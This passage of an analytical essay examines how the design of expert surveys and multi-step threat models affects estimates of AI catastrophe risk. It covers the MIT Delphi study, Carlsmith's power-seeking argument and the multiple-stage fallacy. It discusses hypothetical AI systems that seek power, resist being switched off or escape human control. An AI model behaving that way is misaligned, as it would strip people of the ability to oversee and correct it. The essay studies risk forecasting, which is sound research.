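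The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew that idea fairly well or well. For scalable oversight, or methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 58% and 23%.

A line on a form describing how an AI system might resist being switched off could be new information to these experts. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

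Experts can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, even though most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The link between knowledge and concern could also arise because people who already fear a danger are more likely to read about it. The percentages may not hold for the field as a whole, because the response rate was about 10% and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

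Field also gave each expert one of four short texts at random. Three warned about dangers from advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Agreement with statements about AI risk changed only slightly afterward, not enough to show that the texts had any effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts only need a reminder. But only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect a small change, and Field measured agreement on a five-point scale instead of asking for probabilities.

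The AI Impacts data could help explain why naming loss of control raised estimates, because respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If people learned something new from the wording, the gap between the two versions should be widest among those who had hardly thought about that impact. An equally wide gap among those who had thought about it a great deal would suggest that the wording made the risk more salient or that respondents misread the question.

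No version of the question named the slower routes to catastrophe. One of Field's respondents wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as rising inequality and the loss of a common view of the world. "Future AI advances" covers such harms without mentioning them, and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may draw readers' attention away from them. A fourth version naming these harms would show whether that raises estimates as much as naming loss of control apparently did.

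## AI expert surveys built on a fixed list of risks

Readers can check the answers to a survey with a single list of risks against the rules of probability and against an even split, even without a second version for comparison. Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts allows both checks. The experts gave 18 of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

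The 24 probabilities add up to more than 260%. This is possible because catastrophes can occur in several categories at once, but it means the probabilities barely constrain the overall risk. Some of the answers are also close to an even split. Bias could explain this, but so could sharp disagreement among the experts or a loose definition of catastrophe.

### How the experts answered

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. In the later rounds, experts found their earlier answers already filled in and could keep or change them.

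This feedback can help experts notice that they misread a definition or overlooked an argument. It is less likely to remove a bias that comes from the list, because all the experts worked from the same list and would see the biased average as the group's opinion.

Experts rated only the subdomains in which they said they had expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The counts for all 24 subdomains add up to 2,296, so the average expert claimed expertise in about eight.

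For each subdomain, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says the experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk in question between 2025 and 2030. They answered once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The probabilities below are for business as usual unless the text mentions measures.

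| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 | none to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
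| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

Experts divide 100 points among the five levels separately for each subdomain, so adding a subdomain can only raise the total.

Saeri and colleagues considered a longer list impractical. For each subdomain, an expert already gave ten numbers for the two scenarios, plus 28 ratings of who is vulnerable to the risk and who is responsible for it. That comes to about 300 answers for an expert in eight subdomains. The researchers acknowledge that one item on a short list can cover very different threats. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, includes both national programs for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse an ordinary AI tool. They suggest that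 later studies divide the highest-priority risks more finely.

### What the probabilities add up to

Saeri and colleagues state some of the 24 probabilities exactly, and their other results imply a minimum for the rest.

| Subdomain | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% |
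| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| Governance failure | about 14% |
| False information | 12.8% |
| Environmental harm | at least 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | at least 11% |
| Nine other subdomains | at least 10% each |
| The remaining six | at least 5% each |
| *Sum* | *at least 264%* |

The minimums for environmental harm, inequality and the last six subdomains come from the answers for a future with measures against AI risks. Using these answers as minimums assumes that such measures do not make a catastrophe more likely. PPC Land's trade press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17% for environmental harm under business as usual. Using that figure would add five points to the sum.

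If the subdomains were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 94%. (Counting only the 18 subdomains above 10%, and giving each exactly 10%, yields 85%.) At the other extreme, if every catastrophe also counted as one caused by dangerous capabilities, the subdomain with the highest figure, the chance would be 21.5%.

The sum equals the expected number of subdomains with a catastrophe, however much the subdomains overlap. That number is at least 2.6. Dividing it by the overall chance of catastrophe gives the average number of subdomains involved when any catastrophe happens. If the 24 figures are right and the overall chance is 30%, a catastrophic future involves about nine subdomains on average. If the overall chance is 50%, the average is about five.

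An average of nine categories per disaster is high, even for a taxonomy that lists causes alongside effects. If an AI system escaped human control and killed millions, experts might count the disaster under seven categories: misalignment, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of transparency, multi-agent risks and loss of human agency. Few would also count it under environmental harm or toxic content. If an average of nine is implausible, then probably either the overall chance is higher than 30% or some of the 24 figures are too high.

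Saeri and colleagues warn against interpreting the results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask experts for that probability, and they think catastrophes in different subdomains are likely to be correlated. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against combining the figures into one.

A different group rated each subdomain, so the sum isn't any single expert's opinion either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the areas they specialize in. If so, each risk's figure comes from the people most alarmed by it, and the total would be high even if every expert were consistent. In the experiment with Israeli physicians, by contrast, the physicians rated different outcomes for the same patient and had no reason to favor the one they were given.

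Asking a comparable group of experts for the overall chance of a catastrophe from AI would have allowed a limited test. That chance cannot be lower than the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, so if the group had answered 10%, at least one of the two figures would have to be wrong. An answer of 30% or 90% would have been consistent with the figures for the separate risks, so the test could detect only a large error.

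### How the headline depends on the list

The count of subdomains above 10% attracted the most attention. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary of the project, lists "18 of 24" first among its findings. In the press release, Neil Thompson calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability of catastrophe across so many areas, and adds that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

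A count such as "18 of 24" depends on how the taxonomy divides risks. If the same experts had rated the seven broad domains coherently, at least five would have exceeded 10%, because a domain is at least as likely to produce a catastrophe as any of its subdomains. The reported count could then have been "five of seven" or "seven of seven", even though the experts' beliefs were the same.

Finer categories could make the result look less alarming. If weapons and cyberattacks, at 21% in total, consisted of three equally likely and independent dangers, experts with coherent estimates would give each about 7.6%. The list would then have 26 entries, 17 of them above 10%, and what had been the second most dangerous entry would no longer be counted. Experts prone to subadditivity would give each of the three parts more than 7.6%. If that put all three above 10%, as it perhaps would, the split would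 raise the count instead of lowering it.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite dam safety guidelines. A dam has an obvious physical boundary, but the scope of a category like "weapons and cyberattacks" depends on how the taxonomy's writers defined it. A regulator who applied a threshold to each category separately could therefore bring a risk under the limit by splitting its category, without making anyone safer.

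The 10% mark is also a convenience. Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level and note that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a subdomain across it. The 95% confidence interval for false information, one of the five subdomains they rank as most severe, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so even that subdomain might belong below the mark.

### One disaster under several headings

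Saeri and colleagues describe the overlap between categories differently in their supplement and their paper. In the supplement, they explain that they chose the MIT taxonomy partly because its designers meant it to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks. In the paper, they acknowledge that dangerous capabilities and weapons "overlap in practice". The paper's account is closer to what the taxonomy's designers wrote, and the experts' comments support it.

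Dangerous capabilities and weapons also have nearly the same probability, at 21.5% and 21.0%. The weapons category requires a person to use AI as a weapon, whereas dangerous capabilities also covers accidents and misaligned systems. An expert who mainly fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen could reasonably enter the same number under both. This danger would then occupy two of the five places on the study's list of the most severe risks. If the survey had merged the two categories, another risk would have moved into the top five.

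The power centralization and inequality subdomains share even more wording. The definition of power centralization includes "increased societal inequality" as a result, and the neighboring inequality subdomain covers social and economic inequality caused by AI.

Overlap is harder to correct when experts disagree about whether to count a cause at all. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm, reasoning that other categories already covered its serious consequences. A third described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk themselves. These experts could agree completely about which disasters are likely and still give very different estimates on the survey.

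Removing competitive dynamics and governance failure from the list would lower the total by about 31 points without making any disaster less likely. A list of effects alone would give a smaller total than one that also includes their causes, so anyone comparing totals from two surveys would first have to check how many causes each survey lists.

Some experts also used the categories in their own way. One described the multi-agent risks subdomain as "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals", which is closer to the definition of misalignment. As with fault trees, such relabeling makes it unclear which risk a figure refers to.

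### What counted as a catastrophe

The form's financial threshold for a catastrophe was much less severe than the mass death many readers will associate with the word. Saeri and colleagues originally set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Losses from ordinary crime may already be large enough to meet even the higher threshold. Several experts treated it as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. One wrote that financial scams using AI already exceed that rate, and another said the same of cyberattacks that use AI. Someone who believes this can give a catastrophic rating just by expecting current losses to continue, without predicting a disaster.

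Another expert objected that AI could cause a "catastrophe" in a flourishing economy, because a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if everyone else benefited. The expert also asked how to classify losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, since the form had no level for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they decided against a sixth level because it would have made the form harder to fill in.

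The experts also differed on the baseline for measuring AI's harm. One asked whether to count all harm from biased AI systems or only the harm beyond what would happen without them. Another, commenting on the loss of a shared reality, cited the cost of the war in Ukraine and deaths during the Covid pandemic, most of which AI did not cause. An expert who counts all the harm in an area that AI affects will give much higher probabilities than one who counts only the harm AI adds.

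Comparisons with forecasting tournaments reveal little about the effect of a long list, because the studies differ in other ways. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described by Karger and colleagues, defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The tournament also included superforecasters, whereas the Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk.

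Saeri and colleagues note that their judgments agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its financial threshold is closer to theirs, but its death threshold is far lower. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

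The definitions may have biased the estimates against slow routes to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, and that this could have systematically affected the estimates. They also concede that some catastrophic scenarios do not fit neatly into any category.

A gradual loss of control would most naturally belong under "Loss of human agency", but the experts who rated that category were thinking of very different things. One gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe, citing gradual disempowerment and values that become permanently fixed. Another gave it a 10% chance of severe harm, describing people who depend on chatbots for emotional support and may be driven to suicide. The category's average mixes judgments about the future of civilization with judgments about a mental health problem,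 so it could be low even if every expert who considered gradual disempowerment thought it likely.

### How close the answers came to an even split

Each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels, so an even split would put 20 points on "catastrophic". According to the ignorance-prior account, people who know little about a risk should assign close to 20 points to that level. Four of the five confidence intervals that Saeri and colleagues report for the most severe risks include 20.

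| Subdomain | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Includes 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | yes |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | yes |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | no |

The experts spread their points less evenly over the other levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* averages the points by multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results. An even split across all five levels gives 3.0, while the five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. For dangerous capabilities, the points not given to "catastrophic" averaged about 3.1, compared with 2.5 for an even split over the other four levels, so the experts leaned toward substantial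 and severe harm and away from the two mildest levels.

The experts also thought catastrophe was less likely when the scenario included pragmatic measures against AI risks. Their estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. The form had five levels in both scenarios, so the experts must have been responding to the content of the question.

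Individual comments show that some experts did not split their points evenly. One expert put 70 points on substantial harm from discrimination, 30 on severe harm and none on the other three levels. Under the weighted-average formula, any pull toward an even split would have left a few points on every level. Suleymanov's formula allows empty levels, because a probability of zero stays at zero. With its exponent at 0.7, the same answer could come from a private belief of 77% for substantial harm and 23% for severe harm.

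A weaker pull toward the even split is harder to rule out. Even with measures in place, all 24 subdomains had at least a 5% estimated chance of catastrophe. The weighted-average formula gives the same minimum when λ = 0.25, because experts who considered a catastrophe impossible would still report a quarter of the even split's 20%, or 5%. A λ of 0.25 is well within the range that Ding and Feldman's replication implied for members of the public.

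If every expert had this amount of pull, correcting for it would hardly affect the top of the list but would change the bottom a great deal:

| Reported chance of catastrophe | Chance after removing a pull of 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 12.8% | 10.4% |
| 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5.0% | 0.0% |

A subdomain would need a reported figure of at least 12.5% to stay above 10% after the correction. Seven of the 18 certainly reach that figure, and environmental harm does too if PPC Land's number is right. The floor would also contribute five points for each of the 24 subdomains, or 120 of the 264 or more points in the sum. On a list of 48 subdomains it would contribute 240, so a finer taxonomy could inflate the sum even if the bias in each subdomain is modest.

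The estimate for AI welfare is the most suspect, because respondents who don't understand a question have the most reason to spread their points. The ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems, and the comments showed that experts struggled to apply the levels to this subdomain. It also received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, though one expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk, as described, was nothing. Saeri and colleagues left the subdomain out of their main charts and caution against reading its low rating as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

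A floor can have other causes, though. The published figures are averages, so a figure of 5% could mean that one expert in 20 is certain of a catastrophe and the rest rule it out. The comments about scams and cyberattacks show that some experts thought current losses had already passed the threshold. Another expert expected people to make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems can suffer, which would be a catastrophe for humans and would fit the survey form.

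Disagreement among experts can also produce an even average. Suppose five experts each put 60 points on a different level and 10 points on each of the other four. The group's average is 20 for every level, although no expert answered evenly. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so averages near 20% are weak evidence of bias on their own.

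The data are public, so anyone can check whether individual answers cluster around 20 points per level or vary widely. Experts also rated different numbers of subdomains. If those who rated many gave more similar answers across subdomains than those who rated few, they may have been relying on a default answer. This evidence would only be suggestive, because people who claim expertise in 20 areas probably differ in other ways from those who claim it in two.

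The list of levels may therefore deserve as much attention as the list of risks. The single "catastrophic" level covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction. If the form kept its 24 risk categories but had separate levels for catastrophe and extinction, an even split over the six levels would give the two together 33% instead of 20%. If it instead added a level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, an even split would give catastrophe 17%.

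### Choosing three concerns

In another of the study's questions, experts had to choose among the 24 risks, picking up to three that they were most concerned about over the next five years, whether or not they had expertise in them. If every expert had picked three at random, each risk would have been on about 12.5% of the lists.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
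| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |
| *Even split* | *12.5%* |

Random choices would rarely move a risk's share more than four or five points from an even split, so the experts clearly had preferences. If everyone used all three choices, the five risks in the table received 39% of all choices, compared with 21% under an even split. The other 19 risks appeared on fewer than 10% of the lists on average. A bias toward an even split could have narrowed the differences between risks, but it cannot explain their order.

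The order of the risks depends on how the taxonomy divides each area. It lists disinformation and the loss of a shared reality separately, although they are closely related. The share of experts worried about at least one of them could range from about 22%, if the same experts chose both, to nearly 44%, if no expert chose both. The higher figure is far above the share for weapons and cyberattacks, which came first partly because the taxonomy groups cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons as one risk. Listing them separately might have split those choices and moved another risk to the top.

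Splitting an area into more categories can therefore make each one rank lower when experts pick their favorites, much as the 51 codes used by O'Donovan and colleagues made individual worries look rare. But when experts rate each category separately, splitting can raise the area's total.

Some experts divided the risks differently from the list. One named AI-enabled cyberweapons and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons as two of three main concerns, though the taxonomy puts both in a single category, weapons and cyberattacks. Another worried that vast numbers of interacting AI agents could gradually slip out of human control, and used all three choices for different parts of that worry: loss of human agency, multi-agent risks and misalignment. If the list had a single line for loss of control, the same worry would have taken up one choice and left two for other risks.

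Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that experts care about something the severity scale does not fully capture. One expert who chose overreliance described it as a gradual, self-reinforcing loss of human judgment that is very hard to reverse. That kind of harm has no obvious death toll or financial cost, so it would be easier to name as a concern than to rate for severity.

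Ranking risks by average severity can also hide rare disasters. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm averages 3.0, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Experts gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for competitive dynamics or false information, but those two were among the five most severe risks and misalignment was not. An organization that sets priorities by average severity would therefore rank misalignment lower than one that uses the chance of catastrophe, even if both used the same expert answers.

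### A survey with room for other scenarios

The Delphi form had no residual category, so its results cannot show whether experts give too little probability to unlisted dangers. An older survey, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in 2020, included one. They asked AI safety researchers to divide probability among five scenarios for an existential catastrophe caused by AI and a sixth option, "other scenarios". They published the answers of 75 researchers in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

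An even split over six options would give each 16.7%. The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Pruning bias should make respondents underestimate the residual category, but it had the highest median. These researchers evidently kept in mind that a catastrophe might take a form the survey didn't describe.

The residual category ranked first, which rules out the strong version of the effect, in which people treat a list as practically complete. Its 20% share may still be too low, since nobody knows how large it should have been. If the five scenarios cover only half of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, 20% is much too low.

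The medians also count against a strong pull toward an even split. If everyone had divided the probability evenly, the six medians would add up to 100%. They add up to between 72.5% and 80%. The individual answers were far from uniform, and medians can add up to less than 100% when people put a lot of probability on a favorite scenario and little on the rest. For example, if six researchers each gave 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the others, every median would be 10%, even though every average would be 16.7%.

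Safety researchers may be unusually resistant to both effects, because they argue about such scenarios for a living and know how incomplete the standard ones are. That would fit Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens the pull toward an even split. The form may also have helped, because its list of only five named scenarios was visibly incomplete, like the short form that the Stanford doctors saw. An expert who has just read 24 definitions might find it harder to think of a risk they leave out.

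Researchers could test this with a version of the car experiment in which one group sees the five scenarios and another sees the 24 risks, with a residual category on each list. They would also have to ask the first group how much of its "other scenarios" estimate belongs to the risks that only the second group saw.

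## Threat models that multiply the probabilities of several steps

Dividing a threat model into more steps tends to lower the estimated probability, unlike dividing a list of risks more finely, which tends to raise the total. In the best-known AI example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six probabilities to get about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Critics argue that long chains like this produce underestimates, but people who judge a whole chain at once tend to overestimate its probability.

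### Routes joined by OR and steps joined by AND

Fault trees can contain both kinds of division. Any one of the branches that meet at an "OR gate" is enough to cause the failure, whereas all the branches that meet at an "AND gate" have to occur. The main branches of the car tree were alternatives, since a flat battery can stop a car by itself.

The probabilities of alternatives add if no two can happen together. For steps, the rule is

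P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B assuming that A has happened.

Suppose the friend with the morning flight has a 10% chance of finding her train canceled and, if it is, a 30% chance of finding no taxi. Her chance of missing the flight this way is 3%. If someone remembers that she also has a 2% chance of oversleeping, the total rises to 5%. If someone points out that the airline closes the gate on time for only 90% of flights, the 3% falls to 2.7%. Both changes improve the estimate if it had overlooked these facts.

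Splitting a step into smaller ones shouldn't change the overall probability. If a step has an 80% chance of success and an analyst splits it into four equally likely steps, each must have about a 95% chance to keep the total at 80%. An analyst who cautiously gives each of them 90% ends up with 66%. The gap widens if the step is split further and each part still gets 90%.

| Number of steps | Each at 95% | Each at 90% | Each at 80% |
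|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 26% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 14 | 49% | 23% | 4% |

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Each premise in the table after the first assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the final median answers of a group of superforecasters who later judged the same premises.

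| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
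| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| *Product of the six* | *5.1%* | *0.2%* |
| *Stated estimate of the whole* | *about 5%* | *1%* |

Adding two steps at 90% each would lower Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% to 4.2%. Adding four instead would lower it to 3.4%, or to 2.1% if each added step were 80%.

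In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six original figures in the report. Small increases in those figures would account for the change. If every 65% became 74%, the 80% became 91% and every 40% became 46%, the product would be 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith also describes the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of curiosity despite weak incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. That addition doesn't cover catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or ones that involve no power-seeking.

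Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, to check whether the number of premises mattered. The product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number made no difference, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer and was trying to keep the versions consistent.

### What the superforecasters' answers can show

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. In September 2022, 21 of them answered independently. They then discussed their answers online, others joined, and the group gave its final forecasts in May 2023.

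The final estimate of the whole, 1%, is almost five times the product of the six medians. This gap does not by itself show that multiplying steps produces underestimates, because each median can come from a different person, so their product need not match anyone's opinion. In the first round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, higher than the median estimate of the whole, 0.3%.

Individual answers avoid this problem. Of the 17 people whose first-round answers allow a comparison, 13 gave an estimate of the whole that was equal or very close to the product of their own six answers. They probably just multiplied, so their answers don't show what they would have said without the steps.

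Three of the other four forecasters gave an overall probability higher than the product of their steps. One gave 5% when the steps multiplied to 0.007%, another gave 15% when they multiplied to 0.4%, and the third gave 5% when they multiplied to 2.8%. The fourth gave a lower overall probability, 12% compared with a product of 16%. Rounding can't explain the two largest gaps, but those forecasters may have been counting routes outside the chain or may have misread a premise.

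A shorter chain also gave a higher figure. The group put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2070 at 40%. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is 11 times the product of the six premises. Much of the difference may be legitimate, since the shorter chain allows another 130 years and covers more kinds of disaster.

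The number of steps cannot explain why the superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith, because both used the same six. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three steps than he did. They disagreed with him most about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. They also disagreed about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values.

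### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, multiplying their probabilities and trusting the tiny result. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. After Trump survived the first four, his chance of surviving the last two was 25% by Silver's method, but prediction markets had it at 74%.

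One failed forecast doesn't discredit a method, but Yudkowsky identifies three ways this method can fail. First, when people estimate the probability of a later step, they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages that each seemed to have even odds is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, and so has a better chance in the fifth.

Treating the steps as independent can make the estimate far too low. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps toward disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. The third then has an 89% chance, and the rest have about 90% each.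 The correct product is 27%, or 17 times as high.

Yudkowsky's second objection is that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, so not every listed step has to happen. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound because it omits these other ways.

The third is that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If they won't go above 90% for any step, a skeptic can make any event look improbable by adding steps. The even-split account predicts this reluctance, since an even split between a step happening and not happening pulls answers toward 50%.

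However, that pull also raises the estimates of unlikely steps. If a chain has five steps at 95% and one at 1%, the true product is 0.8%. With λ, the strength of the pull, at 0.2, an analyst would report 86% for each of the five and 10.8% for the sixth. Those estimates multiply to 5%, which overstates the risk sixfold.

If the pull toward 50% was equally strong on every premise, it had little effect on Carlsmith's estimate. His 95% for the last premise means that λ is at most 0.1, and removing a pull of that size raises the product only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because the likely premises go up but the two at 40% go down. For the superforecasters' medians, removing a pull of only 0.05 would halve the product, mainly because of the 5% for disempowerment. Poor conditioning and missing routes are therefore more serious objections to these two estimates than a reluctance to give extreme answers.

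Twelve specialists had reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecasters did, and two of them were worried about the fallacy. One gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The other left out the premise about incentives, merged the last three premises into one and gave the three resulting steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for an overall risk of more than 77%. Both reviewers thought catastrophe was likely whatever the format, so their answers don't show how much merging the premises contributed to the higher estimate.

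Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a particularly bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional. He had also left out alternative routes on purpose, because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases in which the method had helped or failed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in a large forecasting tournament, who had recalled on Kaufman's Facebook page that the tournament's best forecasters used the method all the time. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that careful people can break a question into stages without being badly misled.

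Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to go a certain way. Someone who compresses an argument into one or two premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, may overlook how many conditions it depends on. Even if multiplying steps biases the result, that wouldn't show that direct estimates are better.

### When detail makes a story more convincing

In a betting experiment that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. They put each marble back before the next draw, so the chance of seven reds was only 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance.

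Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. As a result, people overestimate the probability that every event in a long series will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one will. If AI forecasters do the same, a direct estimate of Carlsmith's whole argument could be too high, and the superforecasters' 0.2% could be closer to the truth than their 1%.

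In the conjunction fallacy, added detail even makes an event seem *more* probable. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. A second group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The invasion added a condition, but it also supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more believable. AI researchers showed a similar pattern when they gave a median probability of 5% to extinction from AI in general but 10% to extinction from loss of control over AI.

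Detail can thus raise or lower a likelihood estimate, depending on how people use it. Someone who reads Carlsmith's six premises as a story may find the outcome more plausible with each added detail, while someone who multiplies their probabilities will get a smaller number at each step. Carlsmith worried about the first effect too. The argument felt like "a very specific way things could go", and Carlsmith suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

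### Cyberattacks in up to 14 steps

More recent threat models have many more numbers to estimate. For the research organization SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by a state. They calculated the expected damage per year for each one as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

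The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and stealing data. They included only tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and asked for the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

When a step contains alternative techniques, its probability depends heavily on how the modelers combine them. If two independent techniques each work half the time, the step's probability is 25% when the attacker needs both, 75% when either is enough and the attacker can try both, and 50% when the attacker has time to try only one.

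The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The full set of questions for that model required 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. To save work, the team did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This may also have prevented some errors, since reluctance to give probabilities near 100% causes the largest errors on such steps.

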